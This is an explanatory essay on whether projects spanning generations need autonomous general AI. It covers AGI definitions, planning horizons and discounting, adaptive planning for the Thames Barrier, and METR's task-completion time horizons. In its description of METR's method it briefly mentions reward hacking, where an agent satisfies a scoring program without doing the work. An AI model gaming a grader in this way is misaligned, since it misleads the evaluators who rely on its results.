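# Whether Long-Term Planning Requires Autonomous General AI

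## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Long-term planning means choosing actions now for results years or generations away. Artificial intelligence (AI) already helps with many kinds of plans, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT. A person asks for a budget, a schedule or a piece of code, reads the answer, and decides what to do next. Some people argue that such assistants solve only near-term problems. In their view, a project that lasts for generations, such as settling another planet, needs a machine that has the range of a capable human mind and pursues a distant goal on its own. Such a machine is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), although definitions vary and several do not require it to work on its own.

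Set out as an argument, the claim runs:

1. Present AI assistants can handle only near-term problems.
2. Projects that last for generations need long-term planning.
3. Only autonomous general AI can supply planning of that kind.
4. So projects that last for generations need autonomous general AI.

Line 4 follows from lines 2 and 3 alone. Line 1 supports line 3 by ruling out assistants as a possible source of long plans. It does not rule out other sources, such as specialised planning software or the councils, agencies and trusts through which people have run long projects for centuries.

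The lines need different kinds of evidence. Line 1 is about present machines, and researchers can test it by measuring how long a task they finish, whether their plans are valid, and how well they run a business through a simulated year. Line 2 depends on how far ahead anyone has to fix decisions in such a project, and on how many decisions can wait. Line 3 is false if some other arrangement does the job, so testing it means trying the alternatives: long-running systems assembled from assistant models, models trained towards distant outcomes, and institutions that keep a project on course across generations. Space settlement is probably the hardest case for those alternatives, because distance cuts a crew off from help on Earth. Nobody has yet observed an AI system planning across decades, so lines 1 and 3 also need a test that someone still has to design.

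### Language models, assistants and agents

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that predicting the next word requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. On that view, learning to predict words gives a model abilities that nobody trained into it directly.

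Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology singles out this step in o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. o3 learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and use software tools while reasoning, so it can use what it finds to decide what to search for next.

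A language model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The model loses anything outside the window unless other software stores it and puts it back. AI as Normal Technology pointed out that a model of o3's design also does not learn new skills as it works, because that takes further training. A long project therefore needs much of its memory stored outside the model.

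From here on, "assistant" means an AI system that works on requests from a person, who sets the goals and decides what happens next. "Agent" means an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools and seeing the results. Others use these terms more loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of an agent. It quotes OpenAI, which stresses the independent completion of tasks, and Anthropic, which stresses the model's control over its own process and tools.

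A language model becomes an agent mostly through its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, and the harness carries it out and writes the result into the context window. This repeats until the job is done or something stops it.

By late 2026 the same model often both answers questions and operates other programs. ChatGPT subscribers can question OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as they would any assistant, and it can also operate other programs directly. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other errands, such as booking a tennis court. "Present assistants" in line 1 therefore no longer identifies a type of machine. If an assistant fails at a long task, the cause may be the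 model, the harness, or the user's choice to ask one question at a time.

Line 1 had better support a few years ago. Willison (2023) quoted the researcher Jeremy Howard, who thought planning was the visible gap in language models. Howard said they failed badly on fairly simple puzzles that require trying a step and backing out of it, such as colouring a graph or stacking objects, unless their training had included something similar. Newport made a related argument about ChatGPT, but added that other kinds of AI program can simulate the future and that engineers were already trying to combine them with language models. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts the remaining gap in complex, real-world work, such as running an actual café with its staff, suppliers and government paperwork. This claim is narrower than saying that language models cannot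 plan, and it is harder to test.

### Autonomy and generality

The claim is that long-term planning requires a system that is both autonomous and general, two properties that are easily confused. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person's instruction or approval. Generality is how wide a range of tasks and unfamiliar situations it can handle. Existing systems include all four combinations of high or low autonomy with high or low generality.

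| | Little autonomy | Much autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Grammarly, a writing checker: it marks likely errors and the writer accepts or rejects each change | CASPER, a scheduler that NASA flew on the Earth Observing-1 satellite: it rearranged the satellite's activities on board, without waiting for the ground |
| **General** | ChatGPT in conversation: it answers on almost any subject, then waits for the next request | GPT-6 Astra at work as an agent: it operates ordinary software through many steps to finish a job |

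The lower right-hand cell needs a qualification, because a person still gives Astra its job, and the job ends. The kind of autonomous general AI the argument depends on would combine high autonomy with human-level or better generality, and would pursue its goal for far longer than Astra does.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as something that developers choose. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. At the operator level, the user does the long-term planning even if the agent could have produced a plan itself. So if an assistant never looks beyond the current request, its design may be the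 only reason, and observing it in use is weak evidence for line 1. Testing whether it can plan requires asking it for a long-term plan and checking the result.

The two properties are connected in practice. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not settle which level people should choose. They also suspect that the higher levels work well only in a system that knows, among other things, when to ask a human for help. A satellite scheduler needs little of this knowledge because its engineers could foresee most of the situations it would face. A project lasting several generations will face many situations that its founders did not foresee, and someone or something involved will need generality to handle them. Line 3 assumes that whatever has this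 generality must also be what acts without approval, but it could be a group of people or an assistant that they consult.

### What "long-term planning" covers

Suppose the founders of a settlement on Mars want it to feed itself within a hundred years. Somebody has to make a plan that sets out which greenhouses come first, how much power they need, and what must arrive from Earth and when. Somebody also has to carry out the plan by ordering parts, noticing when a pump has failed, and rescheduling everything that depended on it. And somebody has to keep to the goal after fifty years, when the founders are dead and a new council finds that exporting minerals pays better than growing wheat.

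Tests most often isolate the ability to make a plan. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as devising a sequence of actions to achieve a specific goal, and lists it as one part of reasoning, alongside deduction and induction. The definition does not require the planner to carry out those actions.

Carrying out a plan requires more than writing one. A review of AI in chemistry, *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), ranks laboratory systems from advisers, whose human users choose and perform every action, up to closed loops that select and run experiments within safe limits. To reach the top rank, a system that can write a plan must also have authority to act, get feedback from its measurements, recover when something goes wrong, and stay within its constraints.

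Holding to the goal comes closest to what Lassiter and Bent call temporal coherence, which means consistency across memory, context and intent. They list it separately from autonomy and from goal-directed behaviour. The usual failure is goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal a system was given. Holding to the goal also includes telling drift from a legitimate new instruction. If the settlers debate and vote for minerals, for example, a good steward of the project follows the vote.

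A single machine can have one of these abilities and lack another. When Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, it earned seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, the category that includes planning, and zero out of ten for storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 is now well behind the frontier, and a harness can keep notes for a model, but a buyer who had tested only its plans would have missed the weakness that matters most over decades. People have also long divided this work among themselves. An architect designs the building, a contractor builds it, and trustees look after its purpose. Under line 3, one system must supply all three abilities.

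### Three meanings of "horizon"

The term "horizon" can refer to the length of a plan, how long a machine can keep working, or a popular measure of AI progress.

The planning horizon is how far into the future a planner looks when it chooses its next action. A forestry program that schedules tree cutting over the next 100 years has a 100-year planning horizon, even if it computes the schedule in a minute.

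Running time is how long a system works without a person stepping in. A thermostat can run for ten years, but it doesn't plan ahead.

The task-completion time horizon comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. An agent running GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so METR would expect it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

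Confusing these quantities produces meaningless comparisons. A century-long project is different from a single task that takes an expert a century, so dividing a hundred years by GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes does not show that the model fell short by a factor of nearly 400,000. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them. The number of years matters less to the argument than how much of a long project can be divided this way and how much is so interconnected that one mind must handle all of it.

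### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...", without mentioning autonomy. Morris and colleagues rate performance and generality together, put autonomy on a separate scale, and expressly allow that someone might build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes "full" AGI, which performs roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, from "partial" AGI, which has significant but limited autonomy.

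Whether the claim is true can depend on which definition of AGI the speaker has in mind. The Charter's definition includes autonomy, so a project that needs AGI in that sense needs autonomy by definition, but someone still has to argue that the project needs autonomy. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that only answered questions could be an AGI. A settlement might then "need AGI" and get it from a superb assistant, which is the opposite of what the claim's supporters mean. Musser recounts that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI. If they were right, the assistants dismissed in line 1 are already the AGI that people want in their place.

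The dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows that calling a system AGI settles little. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at its launch in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he doubted that the model matches all human cognitive abilities, and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney used the Charter's own wording to dispute the announcement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) had already examined a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones compared five families of definition and found that current systems qualified only under the one that counts task performance alone. He also rated whether each definition takes a clear position on autonomy, and rated the Charter's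 "partial". That rating seems fair because the Charter's definition opens with "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough.

"Autonomous general AI" is clumsier than "AGI" but less likely to mislead here, because it names both autonomy and generality, and a reader can ask for evidence of each. A system that only answers requests does not qualify, however broad its knowledge, because it is not autonomous. A satellite scheduler that runs for years without supervision does not qualify either, since its abilities are too narrow.

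## Work out how far ahead the project must be planned

A project can last a century without a hundred-year plan. A railway can run for 150 years on timetables that its managers redraw every year. But a government can choose a burial site for nuclear waste in a single vote, and the choice is still a bad one if the waste leaks in 5,000 years. Line 2 of the argument therefore depends on how far ahead each decision must be planned.

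### Discounting and the effective horizon

Researchers usually study this question with a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making decisions step by step. For a settlement on Mars, it would have five parts:

- the states the settlement can be in, such as its food stores, working greenhouses and population
- the actions open to its council
- the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state
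- the reward for each action in each state, such as the number of people fed
- a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still affects those probabilities.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, whereas a fixed plan lists steps such as "build a greenhouse in year 12." The founders can make "build a greenhouse whenever stores fall below two years' food" part of a policy without knowing when the stores will run low.

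A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γ to the power t of its full value. Adding up those weights over all future steps gives 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, but less and less:

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
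| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.971 (3% a year, if a step is a year) | 34 steps | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two uses of the discount factor γ. The evaluation discount factor expresses how much the future matters by the project's own standard. The guidance discount factor sets how far ahead the planner looks when choosing an action. A council can care a lot about the settlement's hundredth year and still plan ten years at a time, if that serves the hundredth year best.

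### Plan, act and plan again

Engineers have a standard way to run a long process on short plans, called receding-horizon control. A settlement council that looked ten years ahead would use it like this:

1. Record the present state of the settlement.
2. Work out the best actions for the next ten years, using current forecasts.
3. Carry out only the first year's actions.
4. A year later, record what actually happened, move the ten-year window forward by a year, and plan again.

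After a century, the council will have made a hundred ten-year plans and carried out only the first year of each. Planning the other nine years was still useful because it kept the council from doing things in the first year that would ruin the second.

A project must be planned far enough ahead, but there is often a point beyond which looking further stops helping. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (2026) finds that, even with perfect information about the future, profit rises as the scheduling program looks further ahead and then levels off. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) gives a formula for a sufficient planning window. Planning at least that far ahead costs at most a small, chosen amount more than planning with no time limit. The formula covers only problems whose costs and probabilities never change,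 so a century-long project can use the idea of a sufficient window but not the length the formula gives.

### Why looking further can make a plan worse

With a perfect model of the world, planning over the full horizon gives the best possible policy, and the only reason to use a shorter horizon is to save computing time. Jiang and colleagues showed that in the more usual case, where the planner has estimated its model from limited data, a shorter horizon can give a better policy.

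The cause is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and only one policy can be best (barring ties). As γ approaches 1, almost any policy could be best, depending on the transition probabilities. The more policies that could be best, the greater the chance that one looks best only because of errors in the model.

Suppose the planner knows the rewards and has seen the result of each action in each state n times. Then, with probability at least 1−δ:

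loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAP/δ) / (2n))

The loss is the value the planner gives up compared with the best policy, in the state where the gap is widest. γₑ is the evaluation discount factor and γ is the guidance discount factor. R is the largest reward available in one step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at that γ.

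The part before the plus sign is the loss from not planning far enough ahead. It equals R times the gap between the two effective horizons. With γₑ at 0.99 and γ at 0.9, it is (100 − 10)R, or 90R. It falls to zero when the planner looks as far ahead as the project's own standard requires.

The term after the plus sign is the loss caused by an inaccurate model. It shrinks with more data and grows with a longer look-ahead, because errors build up from step to step. The factor 2R/(1 − γ)² is 200R when γ is 0.9 and 20,000R when γ is 0.99, and P grows as well. The total is therefore usually smallest at an intermediate γ, which rises as the data improve.

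The bound is too loose to set a real project's planning horizon. In this example no policy can earn more than 100R in total, so a guarantee of losing less than several thousand R is uninformative. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculated a similar bound for randomly generated problems. The bound was tightest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and it favoured the full horizon only with more than 900,000.

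The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of experience, and evaluated the results with γₑ at 0.99. The best guidance factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of roughly three steps. But these problems probably favor short horizons, because each action led at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice faded quickly, unlike the effects of choosing a site for a dam.

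It may also be a mistake to look for a single horizon for the whole project. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that a few states can be enough to make a problem require a very long horizon. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), a program chose a horizon for each state, looking less far ahead where its model was less accurate, and learned good policies more efficiently than the alternatives tested. Similarly, the founders of a settlement could plan crops two years ahead but choose a site with the next hundred years in mind.

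A more intelligent planner partly escapes the problem, because it may build a better model from the same data and so benefit from planning further ahead. But some of what will matter in a century depends on elections, inventions and accidents that have not happened yet, and the accuracy of anyone's forecasts at that range needs to be tested.

### Too many plans to check

A planner could seek certainty by comparing every possible plan, but three options a year for a hundred years give about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences, before allowing for chance.

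Clever methods skip most of those sequences, but what they can do in general is limited. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a very simple kind of planning. A state is a list of facts, each true or false. An action requires some facts to hold and then changes others. Nothing is random or hidden. Even so, 300 facts allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and the shortest plan that reaches a goal can be exponentially long. Bylander proved that this kind of planning is PSPACE-complete in general, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems quickly, but nobody has proved it.

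This result concerns the worst case, and Bylander also found restricted kinds of planning that are easy. The result applies to human planners, assistants and autonomous general AI. None of them can count on finding the best hundred-year plan by exhaustive search, so they will all need shortcuts.

In hierarchical planning, the most familiar shortcut, the planner first chooses large stages, such as "secure water" and "grow food", and then works out each one separately. If the same hundred yearly choices are divided into ten stages of ten years, each stage has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. Checking all ten stages then takes about 590,000 comparisons, plus the work of choosing the stages.

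The saving depends on the stages being nearly independent. If the food stage needs a pipe that the water stage left out, someone has to plan both again. A good plan divides the project where little has to pass between stages, and settles early what does pass, such as how much water the greenhouses will receive.

### Planning for decades without trusting one forecast

Public planners already make decisions whose effects last a century, and they have developed ways to do so without knowing what the century will bring. Sea level projections show how widely the possible futures can vary. Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports on a study by Britain's Met Office and the University of Bristol, which projects that the sea around Britain will rise by 0.4 to 0.6 metres by 2100 and by 1.2 to 1.8 metres by 2300. In the researchers' "reasonable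 worst-case scenario", with unstable ice sheets, the rise by 2300 exceeds 15 metres, so no single sea wall would make sense for all of these projections.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts test the plan in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common. They might find that it fails whenever the sea rises fast and building costs double. They then revise the plan for those cases, test it again, and show decision-makers the trade-offs in each version. The analysts need not agree on how likely each future is. The result is usually a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

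Adaptive pathways add a schedule for changing the plan. Planners set out several sequences of actions in advance and decide which measurements will trigger a move from one action to the next. They put off choosing between sequences until waiting longer would leave too little time to prepare.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan is a large working example. London and the estuary depend on 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, including the Thames Barrier. In its *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, rejected a single large investment meant to last the century. It judged that approach expensive and environmentally damaging, and feared building a "white elephant" if the sea rose slowly. The agency chose to maintain and raise the existing defences first. The options of upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new one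 downstream required the same work until 2070, so nobody needed to choose between them in 2012.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options for the barrier. They include upgrading it, adding marshland that can store flood water, and building a replacement at one of two sites downstream. Four have very similar costs and benefits. The three with locks and a second set of gates cost too much to justify at present, although the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it picks first.

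The agency uses ten indicators to decide when to act, including average sea level, the condition of the walls, the number of barrier closures and public attitudes to flood risk. Closures are the clearest trigger. Engineers need time between them for maintenance, so the agency wants to keep the average at or below 50 a year. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program that simulates many possible futures to estimate when closures will pass that limit. Partly because of its results, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let more tides through safely, so the barrier has to close less often.

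The Environment Agency monitors the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. In its first full review, the agency moved the deadline for choosing a barrier option from 2050 to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The review also found that two options the agency had initially favoured had lost most of their advantage over the others, so it kept every option under consideration.

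Several parties share this work. According to the Environment Agency's *Find your role and responsibilities*, a government department sets national flood policy and provides funding, the agency sets deadlines and updates the plan, and 27 councils control development and secure land. Many of the walls belong to riverside landowners, who may have to maintain and raise them. This is long-term planning in the sense of line 2, and the people and organisations doing it have to renew their commitment as staff and governments change.

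In August 2026 Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, rather than in 2070, because its gates close more often than expected. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that a replacement could cost at least £20 billion and take up to 30 years to build. If it takes 30 years, work on a barrier needed by 2055 should have begun in 2025. Monitoring detected the change, but waiting for it may have left too little time to build a replacement. An adaptive plan depends on estimates of lead time, which can be wrong, just as sea-level forecasts can.

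### What it is worth to keep a choice open

An invented example shows why planners take that risk. A town can build a large water plant now for 100, or a small one for 40, designed to be expanded in 20 years for another 80. There is a 30% chance that the town will need the extra capacity.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, 80 spent in 20 years' time is worth 80/1.03²⁰, or about 44, today. The flexible plan therefore has an expected cost of 40 + 0.3 × 44, or about 53, compared with 100 for the large plant.

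Discounting strongly affects this comparison. With discounting, the flexible plan would cost only about 84 even if the town were certain to expand. With no discounting it would cost 64 on average, and the large plant would be cheaper once the chance of expansion passed 75%. People who think a project for future generations should not discount later costs will therefore choose the large plant more often.

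The calculation also assumes that the expansion is ready on time. If it always came too late, leaving the town short of water whenever it needed more, the flexible plan would lose its advantage if the shortage did damage worth more than about 156 in today's money. The small plant must also be built so that it can be expanded, which can mean paying for stronger foundations at the start. The 2012 plan recommended this for the Thames defences because it would save money over the life of the structure, despite the higher initial cost.

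### Decisions that need distant foresight

The need to plan far ahead is clearest for irreversible choices. A new Thames barrier would need land on the riverbank, and the agency has marked out areas of interest at both possible sites. If developers build houses there, it will be very expensive for a later generation to get the option back. So the agency wants rights to the land for every option until it has chosen one. To plan this way, it has to foresee which options a housing estate would close off, long before choosing, but it does not have to predict which one will turn out best.

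Long lead times also lengthen the planning horizon. A barrier option chosen in 2040 should start operating in 2070 and serve until the change expected by 2120, 80 years after the decision. Replanning every year does not shorten this horizon, because once construction starts, planners have to take the half-built barrier as given.

The remaining case is late feedback, where a planner must give up some reward now for information that helps it only later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared simulated agents that gave extra value to information with agents that planned for reward alone, on tasks that allow gathering evidence before acting. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the two kinds behaved identically on the tasks that needed several observations, because the benefit of the evidence came too late to affect their choices. With γ at 0.99, the information-seeking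 agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a task of choosing between uncertain options.

This complicates the advice to look less far ahead when the model is poor. Jiang and colleagues' planner had a fixed set of data. A real project can collect more, but a planner with a short horizon will give little weight to the later benefits of doing so. Settlers who need to know whether their soil can support crops for 50 years have to start trial plots long before the results affect a harvest.

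### A checklist for the planning horizon

Go through the decisions due before the next review, and ask of each one:

1. When is the earliest date that anyone could need the result, and how long will approval, construction and testing take? Count back from that date, using a pessimistic lead time, to find the latest safe date to decide.
2. What would it cost to reverse the decision in 20 years, and which later options would it close off?
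3. When would a mistake show up, and could a trial or measurement started now reveal it sooner?
4. Does looking another ten years ahead change today's choice in any plausible future? If several longer look-aheads leave it unchanged, stop there.
5. How accurate has the model been over that distance in the past? If nobody knows, compare plans across many futures instead of optimising for one.
6. What would it cost to keep the main alternatives open, for example by reserving land or building stronger foundations?
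7. Which measurement will trigger a change of course, who checks it, and who has the authority and money to act on it?

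## Measure the longest task an AI system can finish

Line 1 of the argument is that present AI assistants can handle only near-term problems. Part of this claim is that such a system will fail to finish a job if the job is long enough. METR's task-completion time horizon is the best-known measure of the length at which this happens.

### How METR finds a time horizon

METR works in five steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check.
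2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It puts the model in a harness and runs the agent six times on each task. Reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.
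4. It fits a logistic curve, which turns the length of a task into a probability of success.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

If h is the 50% horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The exponent b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, h was 137 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Those two points make b about 0.8. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will finish about 26% of tasks that take an expert eight hours.

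Extrapolated to a 99% success rate, the same curve gives tasks of about 30 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, a system with a two-hour horizon clearly cannot be relied on to finish two-hour tasks.

When an agent has a 50% chance of finishing tasks of a given length, much of the uncertainty is about which task it gets, because its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

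The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the AI runs, and it leaves out much else that matters to a long project. The people METR timed had no prior context for each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project might be much quicker. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. A long horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a system could run a business for a year, even a simulated one.

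### From minutes to hours

METR introduced the metric in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. By then, the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, METR expected that in under five years agents would finish a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A later version of the paper behind the announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes.

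In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. GPT-5 had not changed, but its estimated horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes.

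*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to tell where the model's limit lay.

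| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so it needed harder tasks. METR published its next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update added tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, and that some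 abilities are still growing exponentially. It puts the doubling time on the earlier chart at four months, or an eightfold increase each year. At that pace, the horizon would take about 23 months to grow from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year. At the old seven-month pace, it would take more than three years. Both forecasts cover only the kinds of task that METR can set and score.

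The update also included work that calls for judgment, but the results were weaker. Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers graded. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these designs useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being one that its staff would want to use. Models probably improved from poor to marginal in a year, much less than they improved at software.

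### How far to trust the number

The weakest part of the method is the human timing. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) wrote that noise in the human times probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

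Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, but changes the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which remains untested. For now, the growth rate is more trustworthy than any single model's horizon.

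In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the group of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative, and that the tasks are artificial. METR's own list of differences from real work supports the second objection: a program scores every task, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize mistakes.

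A settlement on Mars would differ from METR's suite in all four ways, which is a good reason not to apply the suite's numbers to space. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the whole result instead of by an automatic test. But the suite still measures a real difference between models. The low end of Opus 4.6's interval is more than 40 times the high end of GPT-4's, and that gap is far too large to be noise.

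### Real research and freelance work

AI companies can now measure how often agents finish their employees' actual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 58% for analysis. It says agents still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that their work can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a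 lot of effort to fix.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such figures to dispute METR's chart and the forecasts built on it. He calculates that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Forecasters often estimate a new model's horizon from its score on a general index of AI capability, and Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

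Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task. METR timed outsiders, while people who know the work do a company's tasks. Naam cites an estimate that this difference alone could account for a factor of up to ten. If it accounts for the full ten, a factor of about three or four remains.

The choice of 80% also matters a great deal, as a rough calculation with OpenAI's figures shows. Suppose the typical tasks in the two groups take three hours and six hours, and draw METR's kind of curve through each month's pair of success rates:

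| | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 54 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2 hours 20 minutes | about 17 minutes |

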